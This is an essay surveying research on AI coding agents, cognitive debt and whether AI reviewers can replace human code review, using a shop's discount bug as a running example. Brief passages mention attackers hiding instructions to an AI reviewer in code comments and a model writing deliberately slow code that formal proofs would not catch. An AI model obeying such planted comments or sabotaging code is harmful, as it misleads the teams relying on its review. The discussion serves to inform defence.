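Knowing one's own program is different from learning a skill that carries over to the next one. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial on learning with 52 software engineers. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes them as mostly junior. None had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with it, and half had a chat assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

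The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper's figure is 17%. The biggest gap was on questions about debugging, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster either. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it, which would probably take less time with an agent that can do the whole task from one instruction.

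The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked. Four people who handed over all the coding finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Two others also had the assistant write the code but then asked it questions until they understood the result, which took 24 minutes in total, and they scored 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the most curious may have asked the most questions. But the pattern suggests people can learn without writing the code if they make the effort to understand it.

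That makes the trial less discouraging than its headline result suggests. If understanding depends on effort rather than on typing the code, teams don't have to choose between agents and understanding. They can use agents and spend some of the saved time asking questions, though they will gain less speed. Nobody has yet shown that working developers will do this when a deadline is near and the tests have passed.

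All these experiments were short, many participants were students, and the models were weaker than today's. Oertel and colleagues note that better models could change the results in either direction. Developers who rarely have to correct a model may learn less about the code, but they may also find it easier to understand code that matches what they expected.

### Can someone else take over the code?

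*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) examined whether AI-assisted code is harder for the next developer to work on, whereas the studies discussed so far tested the people who produced the code. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new participants, who had to develop them further without AI.

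The new developers took about as long with AI-assisted code as with code written without AI, and their work was of similar quality. Any benefit from the original author's use of AI was at most small and very uncertain. In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% lower with AI, so the original authors apparently saved time without creating extra work for the next developer.

This is good evidence against the common fear that AI assistants fill a code base with messy code that people cannot work on. It doesn't contradict the experiments on authors, because every developer in the second phase was new to the code. If writing by hand had given some of the original authors a better theory of the program, Borg and colleagues would have needed to bring those authors back to detect it.

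The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and each newcomer extended one small piece of work. Naur's compiler took about ten years to decay. The result therefore has little bearing on what happens when agents make thousands of changes to a system and no longtime team member has followed them.

### Cognitive debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, saw something like this happen within eight weeks on her entrepreneurship course. Student teams were building software quickly, until one team found that simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but Storey concluded in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) that the deeper problem was that nobody could explain why the team had made some design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

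She uses "cognitive debt" for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. In her latest definition, in *Cognitive Tours* (2026), the debt shows when no one can confidently explain how the system works or predict the effect of a change. She distinguishes it from technical debt, which is in the code, and from intent debt, which is the lack of any record of what the system is for and why it was built that way. The shop has intent debt if nobody wrote down the reason for the $95 limit, and cognitive debt if nobody on the team knows that the limit affects discounted orders. AI may reduce technical debt by tidying code while the other two kinds grow.

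By this definition, a team doesn't necessarily have debt just because one developer doesn't understand an agent's change. Storey stresses that no single person ever had to understand a whole system, as long as the team together knew enough to change it safely. She also accepts that a team may take on debt deliberately, as her students did to get quick feedback on their ideas.

The experiments therefore measure only part of cognitive debt. They tested individuals, usually within a couple of hours of writing the code, whereas cognitive debt in Storey's sense builds up in a team over months. Other researchers use the term for other things, including weaker brain activity in people who write essays with ChatGPT. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reviewed 76 sources by practitioners, who associate the debt with code that is harder to maintain and a loss of shared knowledge in the team.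 It concludes that researchers still have to develop and validate measures of what individuals and teams understand.

So far there are only warning signs of cognitive debt. Storey lists several, including developers who are reluctant to touch the code, newcomers who take unusually long to become useful, and systems that only one person understands. All of these existed before AI and can have other causes. The easiest sign to count would be surprise, when a developer expects a change to have one effect and sees another. Teams could write down their predictions before each change goes live and track how often they are wrong. If the share of wrong predictions rose after firms adopted agents, and rose less at similar firms that had not adopted them, that would be the first direct evidence that cognitive debt is growing.

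## Does anyone need to understand code that has already been checked?

Suppose teams did keep such records, and their predictions got steadily worse. Some developers would not mind, as long as the software kept passing its checks. They would argue that people can verify code without understanding it, and that programmers already rely on layers they never read, such as libraries and compilers. If both are true, studying an agent's code after it has passed its checks is a waste of time.

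The first premise is true only for requirements somebody has stated, and nobody at the shop had stated one about delivery on discounted orders. How much that matters depends on the second premise, and on whether agent-written code is like the layers people already ignore.

### Permission to forget

Haldar writes in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* that "abstraction is a license to forget". People drive cars and transfer money without thinking about the machinery underneath, and nobody can write an app while keeping in mind the operating system, the processor and the physics of its transistors. Haldar accepts Naur's view that a program's theory lives in people's heads, but adds that the theory has to fit there. Developers manage this by treating most parts as boxes with known behaviour. They should therefore aim to understand only the layer that matters for the decision they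 face, when it matters and in as much detail as the decision needs.

Haldar also thinks the word "debt" makes a lack of understanding sound worse than it is. People take out mortgages to buy houses decades before they could pay cash, and a start-up that needs customers quickly is right to ship untidy code and repair it later. Financiers call this leverage, which increases gains but can also ruin the borrower. A team could likewise choose to ship code that nobody understands yet. But unlike a borrower, who knows how much they owe, the team would have no validated way to measure its cognitive debt.

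Haldar concedes that agents are not compilers yet. In most cases, developers cannot throw away the code and confidently regenerate it from the request, although he thinks they already can for some kinds of app.

### What a compiler guarantees

A compiler may rearrange a program to make it faster, but it has to preserve the program's meaning. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, argues that language models give no such guarantee. Its author asked three leading models of the time to translate into Python a small C function that adds one to a whole number. If the number is already the largest that C's number type can hold, the result is undefined in C, while Python returns a larger number. All three models wrote the obvious Python version and missed the difference.

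The example is weaker than it looks because a translator may choose any result where C leaves the result undefined, and compilers use that freedom too. This objection doesn't affect the article's other point, that the right translation depends on what the original programmer was relying on, which the code doesn't record.

Trail of Bits also objects that models are not deterministic, so the same request can produce different code each time. Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, replies that engineers have always built reliable systems out of unreliable parts, using specifications, tests and feedback. He is right that randomness is not the main problem, because a model that wrote identical code every time could still misread the request. The harder problem is that a request in English often has no single exact meaning for the code to preserve.

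*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) shows what it would take for people to almost never need to read generated code. The programmer writes only a formal specification. A language model writes the code and three kinds of proof, and a separate program checks the proofs. They must show that the code meets the specification, that every valid input has at least one permitted output, and that no input has more than one. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the specification needs just two conditions: the result is in the list, and nothing in the list is larger. Only one number can satisfy both, so the model cannot affect what the program computes.

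This might have saved the shop from its second mistake. A specification that left out how delivery works on discounted orders would permit totals of both $91.80 and $103.80 for a $102 basket. The third proof would then be impossible, and somebody would have to choose a rule. They might choose the wrong one, but if they had also written that a discount must never raise what a customer pays, the two statements would conflict and the specification would fail. Henniger and colleagues recommend this kind of repetition because each extra statement gives the checker another chance to find a contradiction.

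A consistent specification can still be wrong, and the proofs don't cover speed, so a model could write code that is deliberately slow on certain inputs. A bug in the proof checker would leave the model unsupervised. Even when the method works, people have to understand the specification, and most requests to agents don't include a formal one.

### Understanding in order to take part

Haldar was replying to a talk by Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026) accepts that agents are getting better at checking their own work, and welcomes it. He thinks many people who defend understanding are wrong to justify it as a way to verify the work. A person who is only verifying can just approve or reject the work, and may have less and less to add. But a project takes many rounds with an agent, and someone has to think of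 what to do in the next one. People need "a rich set of concepts" about the system to do that. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, highlighted Litt's phrase for this, "understand to participate", and connected it to the danger of cognitive debt.

At the shop, someone who knows that delivery depends on the subtotal might propose a message telling customers how much more to spend for free delivery, but a manager who has never seen the code could have the same idea. Litt's argument therefore supports understanding the system's rules and concepts more strongly than understanding its code, and Haldar could agree with most of it. Understanding the code matters more when its structure determines which ideas are easy to carry out.

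The follow-up task in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues gives the argument some support. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who understood their code better were more successful at adding features. But the researchers told the students which features to add, and the students couldn't use a coding agent to add them. The experiment therefore didn't test whether understanding the code helps people come up with the next idea, or whether they need that understanding when an agent carries out the idea.

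### Explainers, quizzes and small worlds

Litt's first technique is to have an agent write an explanation of each change. In his published instructions, *explain-diff*, he asks for background on the existing system, then the main idea with toy data and diagrams, then a walk through the code in a sensible order, and finally five multiple-choice questions. Litt still reads the diff, but only after the explanation, and he won't send code to others until he can pass the quiz. He applies the same rule when he reviews other people's code.

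A good explainer for the discount would show how the checkout adds up an order before describing the new code, and the quiz might include a question about what a customer with a $102 basket now pays. But an agent that overlooked the delivery charge when writing the code might well overlook it in the explanation too.

He also asks agents to build "micro-worlds", small interactive models of a system. When Claude wrote a script to move Litt's website to an unfamiliar framework, he could only say that it looked about right. He then had Claude build a sort of video game in which he made the move himself, click by click, with the old and new sites side by side. He says this gave him much the same understanding as doing the work by hand, but faster. His third technique is to keep plans and explanations in shared documents where a team can discuss them. He points out that Notion sells a product for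 this.

Litt offers his own experience as evidence, without measurements. Experiments on similar techniques suggest that reading an explanation often does little to improve understanding. Balepur and colleagues' agent showed students its edits and summarised what it had done, but they still understood less than students who wrote more of the code themselves. The six students who also asked the agent to explain the project scored 64% on the questions, about the same as students who pasted the task description into their prompts.

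Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, divided 82 novice programmers into eight groups. After practising with AI, everyone wrote similar programs without it. People who had only been given code with an explanation averaged 31.5, nearly the lowest score. Those who had to work out each step before the AI revealed the line averaged 58.3, and those who reordered scrambled lines or predicted the values of variables averaged about 54. With roughly ten people in each group, none of these differences was statistically significant. The participants were also beginners learning to program, while Litt is trying to keep up with changes to a system he already works on.

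The format of an explanation may matter too. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment with Ivie, a tool that puts short explanations beside newly generated code. Programmers answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly with Ivie and 65.0% with an ordinary chatbot in the editor.

Quizzes work only if people can't guess the answers. One user of Litt's instructions commented that the correct answer was always the longest, so people could pass without reading the questions. Others have since posted versions that shuffle the options and make them similar in length. In a student software course described in *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026), instructors checked each student's understanding in person every week. Understanding improved in the last weeks regardless of how much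 students used AI, but we can't tell whether the checks were the reason because every student had them.

There is some reason to require people to understand the code, as Litt's rule does. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people understood chatbot-assisted code less well than hand-written code, but screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how they checked the two. They ran the tests and the program about as often in both cases.

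Nobody seems to have tested micro-worlds like Litt's. The closest evidence comes from tools that draw a map of a program and mark what an agent changed. Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rasoi*, gave 12 developers such a tool for a week. The maps helped them notice when an agent had changed parts they hadn't asked it to touch, but the study had no comparison group.

*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) randomly assigned 16 developers to use an agent with or without a map. The two groups understood the features they had built almost equally well, with median scores of 6.0 and 5.5 out of 16. People with the map seemed to learn more about how parts were connected and less about exactly where the code was. They also slowed down less on later tasks. All of these results are uncertain because each group had only eight people. All eight people with the map admitted accepting at least some changes without really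 checking them.

The most encouraging experiment is in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* by Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), who built an assistant that asks yes-or-no questions about a design, keeps a list of the answers and then writes the code. Fourteen programmers used Aporia for one task and Claude Code for another. Afterwards, without looking at their programs, they described the rules they had implemented. One wrote that unrelated users "can see nothing", when anybody could open the PDF files. Such mistakes made up 4.7% of the described rules with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code. The programmers made about three times as many design decisions with Aporia, though one admitted to just clicking "yes" on some questions. Participants rarely read the tests that Aporia wrote for each decision.

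An assistant like this might have asked the shop whether free delivery should depend on the price before or after the discount. The shop could have answered before the mistake happened, and in less time than it would take to study an explainer.

### Who answers for it?

Ronacher (2026) argues in *The Final Bottleneck* that if machines cannot be accountable, people have to answer for what machines produce, and so must be able to understand it. Ronacher expects to remain a bottleneck for as long as machines cannot be accountable. One response is to ration pull requests, as the open-source project Pi does.

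Ronacher also considers whether software companies could treat faulty code the way textile factories came to treat bad cloth. Individual weavers once answered for a bad piece, but later the factory took responsibility and simply replaced it. Ronacher doesn't see how software companies would move responsibility from individuals to the company.

The shop's owner can refund every overcharged customer without knowing where the $12 came from. But responsibility also includes deciding whether a change is safe to release, explaining what went wrong and stopping it from happening again. Somebody has to understand the checkout to do these things, though it need not be the owner. A restaurant owner can answer for the wiring without being able to trace a cable, because an electrician can. If agents wrote the shop's code and nobody has read it, there may be nobody who understands the checkout well enough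 to fill that role. Oertel and colleagues cite a focus group of 22 people who saw cognitive debt similarly, as the organisational risk of accepting responsibility for parts of a system that one doesn't fully understand.

Ronacher writes that people must "be able to" understand the code, which is a weaker requirement than already having understood it. The weaker requirement would be enough if people could always learn what they need to in time.

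### The person on the other side of the review

In *What Is Code Review For?*, Glyph argues that review was never a good way to catch bugs, because people get tired, overlook what they aren't expecting, and can't concentrate on more than about 400 lines at a time. Tests and other automatic tools should find the errors instead. Review is useful because it shows a team which kinds of mistake keep slipping through, teaches people how the team works, and lets newcomers challenge old habits.

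These benefits depend on a relationship in which the reviewer knows a colleague's strengths and, after explaining a mistake, can expect to see it less often. Glyph argues that explaining a mistake to a language model is wasted effort because the model doesn't learn from feedback as a colleague would, and that the reviewer should instead add an automatic test to catch the mistake next time. On this view, human review of an agent's code loses much of its purpose even if the code is poor.

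But the developer who gave the agent its instructions can still learn, and so can the reviewer. ezyang, who reviews many AI-assisted changes to the machine-learning library PyTorch, sees review as a way for people to reach agreement (*Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, 2025). Beck uses an AI reviewer when working alone and compares it to "a very thorough checklist", but misses having to explain ideas to someone who pushes back (*party of one for code review*). People can have these conversations without a diff. The shop's developers, for example, could discuss the delivery rule before an agent writes anything, and leave the line-by-line checks to tools.

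### A throwaway script

Suppose an employee wants last year's orders in a spreadsheet for one meeting. An agent writes a script, and the employee runs it once and deletes it. Haldar's argument works well here because the cognitive debt disappears along with the script. Litt's reason for understanding the code barely applies, since nobody will develop the script further, and no colleague needs to learn from a review. To take responsibility for the result, the employee only needs to be able to tell whether the spreadsheet is right, perhaps by comparing its total with the accounts.

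So the employee needs to understand the result, including whether it should count refunded orders, and also what the script has permission to change. If it can alter the live order database, deleting the script afterwards won't undo any damage. Litt's website script also ran only once, but he would keep using the new site, so it made sense for him to learn how the site worked.

### A payment system

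Now suppose the shop's bank is slow to confirm a payment and the checkout tries again. If the first attempt went through, the customer pays twice. At least one person at the shop has to understand the rules that must always hold, such as charging each order once and never refunding more than the customer paid. That person also needs to know how the parts affect one another, as the discount affected delivery.

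Under Haldar's argument, people can forget how the layers below work, including the encryption library and any code whose behaviour is completely specified. The shop can have less to understand by using ready-made parts, which Trail of Bits recommends for login systems. Without a complete specification, somebody should still read the code that moves money, because a double charge can affect many customers before anyone notices.

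Litt's argument is much stronger for payments than for the script, because the payment rules keep changing. Whoever adds gift cards has to know how refunds currently work. Taking responsibility for double charges also requires more than refunding them, since customers and the bank will ask why they happened. If only one developer knows the rules, the shop is in trouble when that developer leaves. A second person should therefore learn them through review or discussion, even if tests catch every bug.

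### A fault at night

If a checkout stops taking orders at 3am because of agent-written code that nobody has read, the person who has to fix it is in a very bad position. Haldar uses Bainbridge's work on automation to explain why. Automation replaces the routine work that would have taught people the system, and leaves them the rare emergencies. He describes programmers as stuck with "enough automation to create distance, not enough automation to create trust".

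Another agent may find the fault faster than a tired developer could, but somebody has to judge its answer. In 2025 a developer asked Claude to fix a crash in Vendetect, a Trail of Bits tool that looks for copied code. Claude blamed a function for calling itself too many times, and rewrote it. The crash went away, but the tool now found nothing. The reviewer had written the original function and knew that it never called itself more than a few times, so Claude's explanation was wrong. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the developer's Mac couldn't tell apart. Agents have improved since then. The existing tests also failed after the rewrite, so this repair could have been rejected without anyone understanding the code, but a person still had to do some debugging to find the real cause.

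Better tools can help people understand an agent's work after it is done. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people examined records of agents' work, either as raw logs or in a visual form. They found errors and their causes faster and more accurately with the visual form. A visual record of how the agent wrote the checkout code might help someone debugging it at 3am, though the fault could equally lie in something that changed later.

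The person on call first needs to know what changed recently, how to go back to the previous version, and whether customers have paid for orders that the shop never recorded. They don't need to understand the failing lines yet. If they can go back safely, someone can study the code in the morning, and Ronacher's weaker demand is enough. But if the new version has been saving orders all evening in a format that the old one can't read, going back could lose those orders. In that case, somebody needed to understand before the release how the two versions store orders.

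## Can machines take over the checking?

If people cannot read every change before a release, other agents could read it for them. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that most software teams should now use agents instead of requiring a human reviewer.

Monperrus claims that agents can serve all the purposes of review that Bacchelli and Bird described at Microsoft, such as finding defects, keeping to a common style and spreading knowledge, and can do so more cheaply. A person reads a diff, but an agent can read the whole file, its history and its tests, and can fix faults as well as report them. He also thinks that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. In his view, reviewers approve code because it looks right and the tests pass, so their approval gives no assurance, and the queue grows as fast as the agents write. Developers at large companies spend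 10% to 15% of their hours on review, and a change often waits more than a day for it. Monperrus believes the bugs people catch no longer justify this time and delay.

He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must answer for the result. He would let an agent approve ordinary features, bug fixes and cleanup on its own, including the shop's discount.

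The paper reports no new experiment, and some of the studies it cites don't support its claims very well. Its main measure of ability is SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems on which the best agents went from solving under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But each problem comes with a description of what is wrong, and a reviewer has to notice the fault without one. The claim that people rubber-stamp agent-written code rests on an article from 2015, before coding agents existed. The paper also says review is partly meant to keep people aware of their colleagues' work, but never explains how agents would do this.

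### How many bugs do AI reviewers find?

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that was later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and the other half were found afterwards. Each AI reviewer received the project as it stood at the time, with no hint that there was a bug, and listed its findings in order of severity. Three language models then judged whether any of the first five findings described the known bug.

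The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. A review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had found 47.7%.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with the best systems it tested finding about a third of 174 known defects in Python projects. Most of the difference is probably due to its use of older models. Both teams tested GPT-5 mini, which found 33.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed in one benchmark and 33.7% in the other. Opus 5 found 64.2% of such bugs.

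Pereira and colleagues also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product. They rated 78% of its comments as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged it by its comments would have thought it was a good reviewer.

AI reviewers do worse on large changes, on changes that mix several kinds of work, and on bugs not visible in the diff. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but correctly described the bug in only 56.2%, so they often missed the bug even after opening the right file. Only about 8% of their steps involved running the code, although Monperrus claims that being able to run it is one of the advantages of agents.

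The same agents did up to 25.5% worse on 800 pull requests from one company's private code. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. An AI reviewer given the shop's original request would probably notice that the code uses "more than $100" instead of "$100 or more", but it is more likely to miss a fault like the $12 delivery charge.

### What would human reviewers still add?

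These results allow a rough test of Monperrus's claim about costs. Of the 1,000 open-source bugs, human reviewers had caught 500. Opus 5 found 719, including 321 of the 500 that the reviewers had missed. Together they would have caught 821, which is 102 more than Opus 5 alone.

Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of each kind, so the 500 is not a measured success rate for human review. The count also leaves out bugs nobody has found yet. The total of 821 depends on people still doing their own review and not just following the agent's comments. In a controlled experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, experts given an AI review found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

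Human review is worthwhile when the extra bugs it catches would cost more than the review itself. Suppose a review takes $50 of someone's time and one change in 100 contains a bug only a person would catch. Catching each of those bugs then costs $5,000. That is far too much to spend on a spelling mistake on a help page, but well worth spending to prevent a fault that charges thousands of customers twice. So Monperrus is probably right about many routine changes, provided a team can tell which ones are routine.

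Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were better than agents at catching problems that would make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs. In a post sponsored by an AI review company, Beck writes that agents make more mistakes when code becomes tangled. A team that gave up on maintainability because only agents would edit the code could therefore make those agents less reliable.

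### False alarms and unused advice

Yang and colleagues counted the known bugs that agents found but not the false alarms they raised, so a reviewer that objected to everything would score perfectly despite being useless.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes Mahmud's test of twelve current models on pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one faulty. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that five models frequently judged that correct code failed to meet its requirements.

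Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes are faulty and a reviewer catches all 10. If it also rejects 2% of the correct changes, it raises about 12 alarms, 2 of them false. If it rejects 59% of the correct changes, it raises about 63 alarms, 53 of them false. Someone has to look into those false alarms, so at the higher rate the reviewer might create more work than it saves.

Developers leave most AI review suggestions unused. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), which also found longer discussions of AI-generated code, examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. However, AI reviewers made so many more suggestions that the number adopted was almost the same for both, about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people.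 Developers left about 73,000 AI suggestions unused.

A suggestion can be good even if it goes unused. In a sample of 383 unused suggestions that had received a reply, 28.7% were wrong and 16.4% were unnecessary, but in 24% of cases the developer had fixed the problem another way.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that look much better. People marked 72.9% of Copilot's review comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. But on GitHub, anyone on the project can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code. And in 114 of 470 unresolved discussions, the developer had accepted the comment. Neither the low adoption rate nor the high resolution rate shows how many comments were worth reading.

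Merge rates are even harder to interpret. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* that developers merged 45.2% of agents' pull requests with comments only from AI reviewers and 68.4% of those with comments only from people. They attribute the gap to noisy AI comments, since most comments on the rejected changes contained none of the keywords they associated with serious problems. But they didn't measure noise in the comments on merged changes, so they can't tell whether the rejected changes had noisier comments. People may also have ignored changes that nobody wanted, leaving only AI reviewers to comment on them.

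### Does an AI reviewer share the author's blind spots?

A second check is useful only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose the agent writing the code and the agent reviewing it each overlook 30% of possible faults. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of the faults get past both. If they overlook exactly the same faults, 30% still get past both, and the review catches nothing new.

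Two agents that use the same model were trained on the same data, so they may misread a request in the same way or treat the same bad practice as normal. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 872 of them the agent was reviewing its own work.

Models may also be worse at correcting errors in their own work than in work from other sources. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own answers, but corrected the same errors when they came from outside. The average "blind spot rate" was 64.5%. The models tested lacked the step-by-step reasoning that current ones use.

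One remedy is to start a new session and show the reviewer the code without the conversation that produced it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), this barely helped. A score that combines errors found and false alarms rose from 27.1% to 28.6%, which could easily be chance.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, examined mistakes that models had really made. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.5, each wrote programs for the same 116 competition problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's, and could rewrite them but not run them:

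| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Repaired | Broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Codex | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Codex | Claude | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

Codex repaired 21 of its own 33 wrong programs, so it could catch many of its own mistakes. Claude repaired 26 of the same 33, but that may only be because Claude was the stronger programmer. The two reviewers did equally well on Claude's ten wrong programs. The worst result came when one model reviewed the other's work, with Codex breaking 13 of Claude's correct programs. A team that chose a different model as reviewer only for variety could end up with worse code.

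Song also compared pairs of reviewers, using 150 errors planted in code and documents that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from a better reviewer. Because the errors were planted, the result doesn't show whether Claude overlooks its own mistakes.

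Yang and colleagues found no benefit from mixing models. Three reviews from the same model together found 60.8% of the bugs, three from different models found 59.8%, and a single review found 57.3%. If the reviews had failed independently, three would have found far more. One reason may be that models from different companies make similar mistakes. Song cites an analysis of over 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors.

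Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they read the same misleading text. In one pull request to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the description of the change stated what the code was meant to do. The code did something else, but every model approved it. An attacker could exploit this trust by hiding instructions to the reviewer in a comment. Monperrus accepts that nobody has a complete defence against such attacks.

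To catch more bugs, he proposes having several agents review each change and requiring all of them to approve it. That would also increase false alarms. If each of three agents independently rejects 20% of correct changes, only 51% of correct changes get past all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### Which changes should a person read?

A model could help a team that cannot read everything choose what to review. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied 33,707 pull requests from agents and trained a model to predict which would take the most effort to review, defined as the top fifth by number of reviews and comments. The model uses only what is known when the agent submits the change, such as the number of lines and files, the types of file, and whether the description includes a plan.

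If reviewers look at the 20% of pull requests with the highest scores, they catch 69% of the high-effort ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pull requests are high-effort. The 200 with the highest scores would include 138 of them, compared with about 40 in a random selection of the same size. The other 62 selected would take less effort, and reviewers would miss 62 high-effort ones.

Most of the model's accuracy comes from the size of the pull request. Given one pull request that takes a lot of effort to review and one that takes little, the model ranks the first higher 96% of the time, and a count of changed lines does so 93% of the time. On projects the model had not seen, its accuracy falls to 83%.

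This could save a maintainer from spending an evening on a sprawling change that the agent will abandon at the first criticism. But it predicts only how much effort a review will take, not how much harm the change could do. The shop's discount changes four lines, so it would score low even though it overcharges customers. The training data make this worse, because a dangerous change that somebody merged without comment counts as low-effort. Dao and colleagues leave the detection of subtle logic bugs to future work.

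Meta's RADAR uses a different score, which predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents and misses the other 40%. This is six times as many as random flagging would catch.

RADAR therefore combines several checks. By default, a change written by a person can skip the usual wait for review only if it is among the safest 5%. For some automated tools, the limit can be as loose as the safest 50%, provided the tool has caused no incidents in the previous 60 days. An AI reviewer must then rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher, and find none of the risks on a set list. If any check fails, the change goes to a person.

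This score, like a count of reverts, reflects only harm that somebody noticed. A company could find out what its automatic checks miss by asking people who know the code to review a random sample of the approved changes. This would also show whether RADAR's low incident rate comes from good checking or from selecting easy changes.

### Tests, specifications and proofs

AI reviewers give opinions, and they can approve faulty code or object to correct code. A test gives a definite result, but only for the cases somebody chose. If the same agent writes the code and the tests, it can put the same misunderstanding into both.

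A specification states what must be true of the code in every case. A computer can test the code against the specification on thousands of random examples. Or, as with Djinnlang, an agent can write a proof that the code always meets the specification, and a separate program can check that proof.

Suppose the shop wants to give refunds when customers return part of a discounted order. It writes two rules:

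1. The refund for an item is the share of its price that the customer actually paid, to within a cent.
2. Refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid for it.

An agent writes this calculation:

```
refund = price of item × amount paid / subtotal
```

A customer who paid $90 for a $100 order and returns a $40 item gets back $36. The second rule seems to follow from the first. The prices of the returned items cannot total more than the subtotal, so the refunds cannot total more than the amount paid.

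But the code rounds each refund to the nearest cent. A customer who buys two items at $50.05 each pays $90.09 after the discount. The refund for each item is $45.045, which the code rounds up to $45.05. If the customer returns both, the shop pays out $90.10, a cent more than it received. Tests with round prices would miss this, but a proof of the second rule would fail at the rounding step. The agent changes the code to round down, and the checker accepts the proof, so the code now obeys both rules for every possible order.

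The rules are still wrong. A customer who wants a $60 jacket can add a pair of shoes for $40, pay $90 and send the shoes back for $36. The jacket then costs $54. The shop meant to give 10% off orders of $100 or more, but anyone willing to return something can get it on a smaller order. No proof can reveal this, because the code does what the rules require.

The shop could instead charge the full price for whatever the customer keeps, which would cut the refund to $30. Or it could decide that happy customers are worth the loss. An AI reviewer might well point out the problem, but somebody at the shop has to choose.

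In this example, people need to read the two rules, but not the code or the proof. They also have to think about what the rules allow, which takes knowledge of the business and its customers. If an agent translated the rules from English into formal logic, somebody has to check that translation too. Monperrus expects developers to become "specifiers", who would do this work. It should take less reading than reviewing every line, but not necessarily less understanding.

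Proving software correct has taken too much work for most projects. When Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 that seL4, the core of an operating system, matched its specification, they needed about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Agents should greatly reduce this work, since they already write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics. But a proof covers only what the specification describes. If the shop's bank records a refund twice, the customer is overpaid even though the proof about the shop's code is still valid.

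### Discussing the change before the code exists

If the worst mistakes are in what people asked for, reviewing finished code means looking for them late. Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, disagreed with Houck about this on a panel and then replied to his essay in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026). She shares his worry that teams will stop understanding their software, but doubts that compulsory review is a good way to prevent it.

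She writes that engineers should "understand systems, not diffs", and asks why teams wait until the code is finished to share knowledge and discuss alternatives. Colleagues could design a change together before an agent writes it, and juniors could learn more by working beside an experienced engineer than by reading that engineer's finished diff. Automated tests could enforce the important design rules, such as which parts of the program may move money. People would then review code only in exceptional cases, such as when a change affects security, could do widespread damage or makes the team uneasy. She doesn't want an AI reviewer to take over the old reviews either, because that would automate them without asking what they were for.

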